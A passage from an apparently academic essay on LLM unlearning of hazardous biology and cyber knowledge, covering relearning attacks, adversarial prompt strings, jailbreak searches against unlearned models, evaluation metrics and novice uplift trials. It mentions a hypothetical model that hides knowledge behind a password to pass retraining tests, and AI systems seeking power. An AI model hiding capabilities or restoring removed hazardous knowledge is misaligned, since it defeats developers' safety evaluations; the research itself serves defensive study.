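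CIR therefore filters the general part out of each update. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and removes those common directions before changing any weights. It stops as soon as the model's loss on ordinary text rises by 0.1%. Across 50 runs, retraining reversed most of the forgetting achieved after a similar limit, but not the forgetting achieved before it. On the biology questions, CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method. The ratio is large mainly because the older method achieved almost nothing. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the older method's lasting reduction was at most 1.25 points. The test sets were also small, with 20 to 30 questions each.

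Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, go a step further with a method called MCU, which makes the unlearning objective itself ignore the common directions. They combined it with CIR and with two basic methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking changes the output of the layers that are thought to hold most factual knowledge. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split:

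| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The result in the last row is much better than what Deeb and Roger found in 2024. Corrected for guessing, 31.6% corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers, compared with 43% for the original model. Some of that 9% may come from clues in the answer options.

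It is less certain that MCU removes the knowledge. In a simplified mathematical model, Xiao and colleagues derive how much of the change along a given direction n steps of retraining will undo:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²n)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, and c is a constant. If retraining undoes 95% of the change in one direction, it undoes only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU works because it makes its changes in directions where retraining is slow to undo them. Such changes would be useful both for blocking access to knowledge that is still in the model and for erasing it, and Deeb and Roger's test can't distinguish the two.

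A badly damaged model can also appear to resist retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a retraining attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU barely lowered the general-knowledge score in the table, so collapse doesn't explain its result.

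### Tests that put the answers in

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many attacks on unlearned models can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their first objection is that a test may teach the model the information it is meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have already known anything about these people. It may have learned how the question writers tend to phrase a right answer. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might have concluded that it had kept the facts.

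Prompts can carry information too. In one attack, a program searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before any question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold up to 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. The attack raised accuracy on roughly 1,300 four-option biology questions to nearly 55%. Recording the correct answers to 55% of them, at two bits each, takes 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

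That calculation shows only how much a string could hold. The search used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the other 1,290 probably came from the model. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, used that model and seven questions to search for a string, and gave the string to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string carried knowledge from the trained model to the original. The string might also have helped the original use knowledge it already had, since nobody had removed any. Testing the string on a model known to lack knowledge of the subject would distinguish between these explanations.

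Their second objection is that the verdict depends on the task. The same kind of string produced 53.9% accuracy when the unlearned model chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it wrote its answer freely. Retraining restored the original accuracy on letters, but recovery was weaker, especially after NPO, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Retraining also needed fewer examples when their format matched that of the unlearning data, so a tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may overestimate how well it worked.

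Even the ranking of methods can change. Feng and colleagues used a compression measure that divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A 20-token answer that needs only an 8-token prompt scores 2.5, and a high score suggests that the model supplied much of the text from memory. On the biology questions, the median score fell from 2.50 for the original model to 1.25 after RMU and 1.58 after NPO. But when Feng and colleagues counted how often a prompt below a set length was enough to produce the answer, both RMU and NPO seemed to suppress the right letter, while NPO made written answers easier to extract.

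They propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model. They also recommend that testers state an "injection budget" (how much information the attack was allowed to add), report results for several formats side by side, and treat memorisation measures as one-sided evidence. If a model can reproduce a text from a very short prompt, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, unlearning may or may not have succeeded.

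### Whether the split between T and V meets these principles

Deeb and Roger designed their split to prevent information injection. To check that it worked for the invented birthdays, they took a model that had never seen any of them, retrained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, which is a little above chance, but picking the best of several settings tends to inflate a score. So retraining on T taught the model almost nothing about the birthdays in V.

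For the facts from pretraining, they had no model to test that had never seen the material. The list of dates probably doesn't teach a model to guess from the form of the options, because every option is a year and its length doesn't indicate the answer. WMDP is more doubtful, because the longest option is often correct, and 628 practice questions could teach a model to pick it. Some of the recovery on WMDP may therefore be newly learned test-taking skill. The denominator doesn't correct for this, since the original model may already be using such clues. Recovery on the dates was similar, though, so such clues are unlikely to explain the whole result.

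The split doesn't meet the second principle, because Deeb and Roger retrained and tested only with multiple-choice questions. One format is enough to show that a fact is still in the weights, as long as the test didn't supply the fact. But a developer who wants to know what the model will write for its users also needs to test free answers.

Feng and colleagues cite a result from Łucki and colleagues (2024) in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After training on five examples from the retain set, which contain none of the material to be forgotten, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. This recovery is hard to dismiss as injection, because five harmless texts can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about virology.

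### The reference model as a standard

Many of these doubts would disappear if researchers could run every test on a model that never learned the material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this comparison as the gold standard, but it is rarely feasible for large models. Small experiments can still show what the comparison would involve.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) casts doubt on definitions of forgetting that compare only outputs. The researchers took a model trained on the forget set and trained it to imitate a reference model that had never seen that set, until their outputs closely agreed. When they then trained both models on the forget set, the imitator picked up the unwanted ability much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned the ability about as slowly as the reference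 model. Of the two imitators, only the one that had previously learned the material had this advantage.

Ren and colleagues define unlearning as minimising the distance between output distributions, and by that definition the first imitator had come close to perfect unlearning. A developer with only the outputs would have had little warning, although the agreement wasn't exact and a thorough enough search might have found a prompt on which the two models differed.

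A reference model may also know something else in place of the forgotten material. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning returns a model to its earlier state. They began with Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on passages containing false facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In the most damaging case, accuracy fell to 44.5%. Next, they tried to make the model unlearn those passages. Unlearning would not succeed if it left the model ignorant of Mandela's birthplace, because the model knew it before training on the passages.

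In that case, NPO brought accuracy back to 63.9%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38.0%. In a slightly milder case, NPO restored the correct answer to 73% of the questions that the original model got right and the corrupted one got wrong, while gradient ascent restored it to 21%. After gradient ascent, the model usually gave a new wrong answer. The two methods would have scored much closer together on a benchmark that only checked whether the false answer was gone.

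NPO used only the false passages, so the correct facts must have survived in the model. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the corruption had made them inaccessible but left them available. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, for both the corruption and the unlearning, so NPO may have needed to do little more than cancel the addition from the corruption. When they damaged the model's knowledge more broadly, by replacing the real names in unrelated articles with those of Mandela and four other people, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and none of the methods raised it above 32.4%.

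### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used reference models to test the metrics themselves. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in different ways, and another 30 on similar text without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the first group. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge outscores a randomly chosen model without it, so a useless metric gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

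Their second check was a savings test. They took models that had undergone unlearning and that the metric counted as having forgotten, trained them on the forget set, and compared the rise in the metric with the rise for a reference model:

R = (rise for the reference model) / (rise for the unlearned model), capped at 1

If the reference model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.5, which suggests that the metric passed a model with a head start. They also stored the models' weights at lower precision, which adds no information, and gave metrics a lower mark if the knowledge seemed to return. These are the results for six of the 12 metrics:

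| Metric | Separates models with and without the knowledge | Relearning (R) | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference (MinK) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

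Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how short an opening the model needs to complete the rest of a text correctly. Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data.

The truth ratio was the best metric at telling the 60 models apart, but it did poorly on relearning. None of those models had undergone unlearning. Models that have learned a fact normally give the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones, unlike models that haven't, so the truth ratio separates the two groups well. Unlearning can remove that difference in probability without removing whatever makes relearning fast. A metric that works on ordinary models may therefore fail on the unlearned models it is meant to evaluate. This also weakens TOFU's forget quality score, which is built on the truth ratio.

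Comparison with a reference model also shows when unlearning has gone too far. On a scale of forgetting from 0 to 1, the reference model, which had never seen the answers, scored 0.31, and a model unlearned with SimNPO scored 0.32. A model unlearned with GradDiff scored 0.97, which means it did far worse on the questions than the reference model.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

All 60 of those models got their knowledge of the authors, or lack of it, from fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* reports the same kind of comparison for real knowledge from pretraining. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the text, and the others on text from which a program had removed documents about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list compiled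 from the WMDP papers, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they scored no better than chance on the biology test that shows only the question and compares the probabilities of the answers.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge in by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the papers that the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods. The main comparison was with Circuit Breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, much as RMU does.

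The difference between the two approaches was even clearer after harmless training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, while the protection Circuit Breaking provided quickly wore off. General articles can't have taught the model much specialised virology, so Circuit Breaking must have left that knowledge in place, whereas the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

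Filtered models can still use the missing material when it appears in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, as the argument in *UnUnlearning* would predict. Models with Circuit Breaking resisted this attack. Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking helped against several attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt.

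*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. Pretraining can also make a model slower to learn a subject than if it had never seen the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and periodically ran gradient ascent on medical text during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

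In Ebbinghaus's terms, these are negative savings. If the filtered model needs one unit of training and the other model needs 20, the savings are (1 − 20)/1, or −19. The other model can't have less than zero medical knowledge, so relearning speed must depend on how easily a model can be trained as well as on what it has stored. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that unlearning has removed a fact, particularly when the method is designed to make retraining difficult.

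### Stored facts and dispositions to relearn

The recovery of independent facts is the strongest support so far for the stored-content conception. A model that has kept the date of Juan Carlos's accession can fail every question about it and give the right year very little probability. Tests based on the string-probability and answering conceptions will then count the date as forgotten, but the model will regain it after training on other events. Retraining has an advantage over a probe here because it can recover information that is dormant in the weights.

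A dispositionalist about belief could accept all of this, apparently without appealing to hidden contents. A model that would give the date after a little training on other dates has a disposition to do so, which the ignorant model lacks. But every model is disposed to give any answer after enough training on that answer, and nobody would say that it therefore knows everything. So the dispositionalist has to exclude training that supplies the answer. The natural reason is that the information would then come from the training rather than the model, which is close to the stored-content conception.

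The filtered models also raise a difficulty for the reasoning conception. They could reason with a fact about a virus once they had read it in the prompt, though they had never learned it. A model that remembers the fact and one that never knew it will therefore both show this ability on an unlearning test that supplies the fact and asks what follows. To test whether the model has kept the fact, the question must require it without stating it. If the test is instead meant to measure whether the model could help someone who already has the papers, the prompt should include them.

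## What a claim of reduced hazard requires

A claim that unlearning reduces hazard is about people as well as models. In full, it says that a particular kind of actor, with a particular kind of access, is less likely to cause serious harm with the unlearned model than with the original. If H(M) is the probability that this actor causes the harm when model M is available, the claim is

H(unlearned) < H(original).

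Uplift compares this probability with what the actor could achieve without the model, using search engines, books and other people:

U(M) = H(M) − H(no model)

Suppose someone would complete a dangerous project with probability 2% using the internet alone, 5% with the original model and 3% with the unlearned one. The original model's uplift is 3 percentage points and the unlearned model's is 1, so unlearning removed two thirds of it. Unlearning can't remove more than 3 points unless the unlearned model leaves people worse off than having no model, for instance by misleading them. A developer who knows only that a quiz score fell from 64% to 31% doesn't know any of these probabilities.

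### From a quiz score to less harm

Researchers often treat a lower benchmark score as if it were a reduction in harm. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents some of its experiments under the heading of preventing malicious use, but measures only accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Concluding from low accuracy that harm has fallen requires three inferences: that people can get less of the hazardous knowledge from the model, that the missing knowledge makes the model's help less useful, and that less useful help means fewer people succeed in doing harm.

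Li and colleagues tested whether the WMDP score tracks hazardous knowledge. While writing the benchmark, they held back 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. This is good evidence that the effect of unlearning extended to more dangerous material. But the unpublished questions are also multiple-choice, so if CUT had only stopped the models from matching answers to letters, both scores would still have fallen. Li and colleagues also claim to have shown that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. The 122 questions can't show that, because answering them isn't the same as helping someone cause harm.

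They are more cautious when listing limitations, warning that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Multiple-choice questions can miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks, and a fixed set of questions can't keep up with changing threats. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

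Whether the missing knowledge matters depends on how easily people can get it elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biology questions mainly cover things a low-skilled person could readily find online. If a model lacks this knowledge, an attacker needs little more than a search to get it. They also respond to the objection that the bottleneck is materials and equipment rather than knowledge, arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round it. These are reasons to think that knowledge could matter, but measuring how much requires experiments with people.

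### Two experiments with novices

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether untrained people could use that ability.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this on computer-based work. Ten people from non-science backgrounds took written tests, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus several leading models. Another 47 people, who could program, each worked on longer problems under one of the two conditions. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase to about three and a half times the original level. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and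 biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what its users will achieve, and a fall in that score may overstate how much help they have lost.

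Much of the help may also have been of a kind that WMDP doesn't test. According to an automated analysis of the participants' written responses, access to models made them 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error (95% confidence interval: 6 to 67 points). A model that has lost specific facts about a virus might still detect an error in a calculation.

The results were much less clear in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models without the usual safety classifiers. Four people with models (5.2%) and five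 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (P = 0.059).

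Neither experiment included an unlearned model, so neither measured H(unlearned). Their results suggest that unlearning could remove an uplift of about 12 percentage points in accuracy on the computer tasks, and an uplift too small for the trial to detect on the core laboratory tasks.

A direct test of reduced hazard would randomly assign people to use the original model, the unlearned model or no model. Running this test in a laboratory would be expensive. If 10% of people succeeded with the original model and 5% with the unlearned one, each group would need about 435 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On computer tasks with success rates of 17% and 5%, about 105 people per group would be enough if each answered one question. Computer tasks are therefore a more practical place to start, although they don't show what people could do in a laboratory.

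### Tacit skill and bad advice

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that the work depends on tacit skill, which people acquire by doing and watching and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can often see that cells are unhealthy before measuring anything. It fits this explanation that both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. A written test can't measure whether someone would recognise unhealthy cells, even if they can describe them.

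Some of the trial's other results don't fit so well. The organisers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without models managed it. Molecular cloning, for which the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, went much worse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the trial's transcripts, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It concludes that tacit skill was not the only barrier, and reports that advice from 2026 models was more accurate.

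If the novices failed because they lacked practice, removing facts from the models would have made little difference. But if they failed because the advice was wrong, better models could provide much more uplift, and unlearning would have more to remove. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on people's inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Their judgement rests on laboratory experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to assume that novices will always fail.

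The effect of unlearning also depends on what the actor already knows. A novice may not notice that a model's advice is wrong, while a trained biologist can discard the bad suggestions and use the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who lacks only one piece of information, which is harmless on its own. A model that supplies that piece could enable this person to cause harm even if it had forgotten everything on a list of hazardous facts. A claim of reduced hazard from novices therefore may not hold for experts.

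### Four kinds of access

What a developer must show also depends on what people can do with the model.

| Access | What must be gone for the claim to hold | A likely false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to a hosted model | Useful answers and reasoning, under any prompt the actor could find | Chance accuracy on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions |
| Fine-tuning of a hosted model | Stored facts that training on other material could bring back | Poor answers or a failed probe before fine-tuning |
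| Open weights | Stored facts, and any cheap way to put them back | Resistance to one method of retraining |
| Documents or web search | The ability to explain and apply hazardous material that someone supplies | Any test without the documents |

A hosted model runs on the company's servers, so people can send it prompts but can't inspect or change it. Li and colleagues designed WMDP mainly for this situation. The relevant conceptions of knowledge here are answering and reasoning, because information that no prompt can bring out or put to use can't help anyone. A model that produces gibberish whenever a dangerous subject comes up might be less hazardous, even if its weights still hold every fact. Someone who only wants safer answers might accept that result, although it would be a false pass for someone who wants proof of erasure.

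The developer needs to test the model with more than a fixed set of questions, because an attacker can rephrase a question, sample many answers, or divide a project into harmless-looking questions. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search broke through the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps, but after unlearning with CUT, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one processor. Two prompts are too few to show how often such attacks would fail, but this test is closer to what an attacker would do than a multiple-choice test is.

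Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. The company can screen the data for hazardous material, but screening won't help if harmless text can restore knowledge that is still in the weights, as five examples from the retain set did for a model unlearned with RMU. A claim of reduced hazard therefore requires the stored-content conception here, and a retraining test is better evidence for it than a quiz or a probe.

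Li and colleagues suggest that a company could apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model. If it does, it should test the final version. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral model on cybersecurity text and found that its WMDP score recovered. The paper's main text says this was the retain set, which would suggest that the knowledge had survived, but a caption says it was the forget set, which could have taught the model the material again.

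Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it without supervision. Li and colleagues say that people could trivially put the unlearned information back, so their work doesn't reduce this risk. A claim of reduced hazard for open weights needs the stored-content conception, but even complete removal isn't enough, because someone with the right papers could teach the material to a reference model. Removal can force an attacker to find those papers and train on them, instead of recovering the knowledge with a few harmless examples.

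A model that resists one method of retraining may not resist another. Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports that defences against fine-tuning have failed when attackers changed the learning rate or used LoRA. A comment under the post describes a harder case, in which a model keeps the hazardous knowledge but reveals it only to someone who enters a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, it could pass a retraining test with all the knowledge intact.

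The *UnUnlearning* argument applies when users can paste hazardous papers into the prompt or the model can find them online, so a claim of reduced hazard then depends on the reasoning conception of knowledge. A test of that claim should compare people who have both the papers and the unlearned model with people who have only the papers.

Models may be less helpful to people who already have the relevant documents. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in a long virology task the key paper. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, which would normally include finding it. But they accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result doesn't show that models don't help people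 who already have the documents.

### Privacy and copyright

Output usually leads to harm much more directly in privacy cases. If a model prints Camila Flores's phone number, it has disclosed it, whatever the skills of the person who asked. The probability of the model printing the number therefore directly measures part of the risk. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because the developer has specific data to remove.

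Privacy requests can have different aims. As Bogen and colleagues explain, someone who never consented to the use of their data may want it out of the training set, whatever the model outputs about them. A low output probability is irrelevant to that request. Someone else may care only about disclosure, which removing their data may not prevent. For example, a model might correctly infer a person's health condition from data about similar people and details in the prompt.

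Suppressing the output can also be enough in some legal settings. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to keep certain results out of searches in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A developer with only this kind of duty could rely on tests of what the system displays.

In copyright cases, a single output can be the infringing copy, but it is harder to judge whether it infringes. US law protects an author's expression, not the facts or ideas expressed, and it covers close imitations as well as exact copies. String probability can be used to test for exact copies, but no formula determines when two works are "substantially similar". Excluding the original works from training doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs won't infringe. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can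 still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's photographs of the character.

A few hazardous facts resemble private strings because revealing them would be dangerous in itself. For those, a developer can reasonably measure the probability of disclosure. But most of the help in the novice experiments came from explanations, corrections and instructions that people had to combine and carry out.

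### Whether to aim for removal

Roger and the WMDP project both argue for removing information from a model because a jailbreak can't extract facts that aren't there. He thinks some subjects, including virology, would be very hard for a model to rediscover from scratch. He also thinks the approach can extend to skills, because most skills depend on information. Writing Python, for example, requires knowing its syntax.

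His concerns include AI systems that might themselves try to seize power. Such a model would act on its own, so the developer couldn't rely on controlling the questions people ask it. If an observer failed to extract a fact, that would be weak evidence that the model couldn't use it. This application needs the stored-content conception of knowledge and tests of what the model can work out for itself.

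Roger suggests teaching models false facts alongside true ones, so that the models can't distinguish them. This could make uplift negative if people wasted time on bad instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. But false answers could also mislead students and doctors, and Roger notes that people might catalogue the falsehoods and filter them out.

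He concedes that removal can't stop someone from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, and that it can't keep a model from relearning removed information from a prompt or rediscovering it. Relearning and rediscovery will become bigger problems as models become more capable.

Bogen and colleagues see limits like these as part of a broader mismatch between what unlearning does and what policymakers want from it. They argue that unlearning changes a model but can't control what people do with its outputs. Hazardous information can also follow from ordinary lessons, such as school chemistry, and removing all of them would make the model much less useful. Policymakers therefore shouldn't expect unlearning to produce a model that can do everything except one forbidden thing.

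This is a strong objection to a guarantee of safety, but a claim of reduced hazard is only a comparison. It can be true if unlearning prevents some people from succeeding, even though others get around it. Bogen and colleagues allow for this when they recommend judging developers on reasonable effort rather than perfect results. Their argument does show that a developer can't infer less harm just from having removed some data.

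Barez and colleagues emphasise that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge. A model might lose a particular hacking technique and reconstruct it from ordinary programming concepts. They also suggest that removing one dangerous chemical synthesis could lead a model to find another, but cite no experiment showing this. Their point about combinations is better supported, because the deep unlearning experiments found the same problem with simple family facts.

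They also warn that unlearning can weaken defences. After unlearning information about a security flaw, a model may fail to detect that flaw in someone's code. The loss can be broad. In Li and colleagues' tests, unlearning with CUT reduced Zephyr's accuracy from 52% to 23% on a general virology exam and from 63% to 50% on a computer security exam. If a less helpful model also slows defenders in finding flaws or responding to outbreaks, H(unlearned) may fall less than expected, or even rise. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, which would reduce the harm to defenders if the company could reliably identify them.

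### Making misuse more expensive

A developer might accept all these objections and still defend imperfect unlearning because it makes attacks harder. A bicycle lock is useful even though a thief with the right tools can cut it. Li and colleagues briefly make this argument when they say their work raises the barrier to entry, especially for people with little skill.

Suppose 100 people want to use a model for something dangerous. The original model would help all of them, but getting the same help from the unlearned model takes a week of technical work that only 10 of them would do. If every fact is still in the weights, unlearning has achieved nothing under the stored-content conception, but it has still cut the number of people the model helps by 90%.

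The benefit depends on whether each attacker has to do the work themselves. With open weights, one of those 10 people could repair the model and publish it, and the other 90 would only have to download it. Someone can also share a jailbreak for a hosted model, but the company may be able to block it or close accounts. This argument is therefore stronger for hosted models.

It also depends on the alternatives. Attackers will use the cheapest source they can find, so the added cost is

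added cost = min(cost of recovery, cost of getting it elsewhere) − cost with the original model.

If recovering the knowledge from the unlearned model takes 50 hours, finding it in the literature takes 5, and asking the original model takes 1, unlearning adds only 4 hours, because the literature is the fastest remaining source. Asking another company's model could reduce the added time to almost nothing. But if finding and understanding the material in the literature took at least 200 hours, recovery would be faster, and unlearning would add 49 hours.

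Accuracy scores don't measure the time, money, data or expertise needed to restore a stated level of help. A more useful report would include them. The retraining experiments provide part of this information because they measure how much data and training it takes to restore a score, but they don't show how many attackers would give up.

### Thresholds for knowledge and for capability

In their safety frameworks, AI companies say what level of risk would require stronger safeguards. Bogen and colleagues note that these frameworks often define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in terms of both the model and its users. An early version of OpenAI's framework rated a model as high-risk if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give someone with basic training enough extra help to create a threat. This threshold concerns capability, meaning what people could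 do with the model, so a low WMDP score alone wouldn't show that a model was below it.

Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in trials with novices on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Li and colleagues propose a different role for WMDP, in which a model that scored above some threshold could be flagged for fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. This would be a sensible use of an inexpensive test, because the experts could clear a model that had the facts but couldn't help anyone use them. It would be much riskier to let a developer skip the fuller evaluation because unlearning had pushed the score below the threshold. The experts would then never test a model that had lost only the ability to pick the right multiple-choice answer,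 so they couldn't discover what it still knew.
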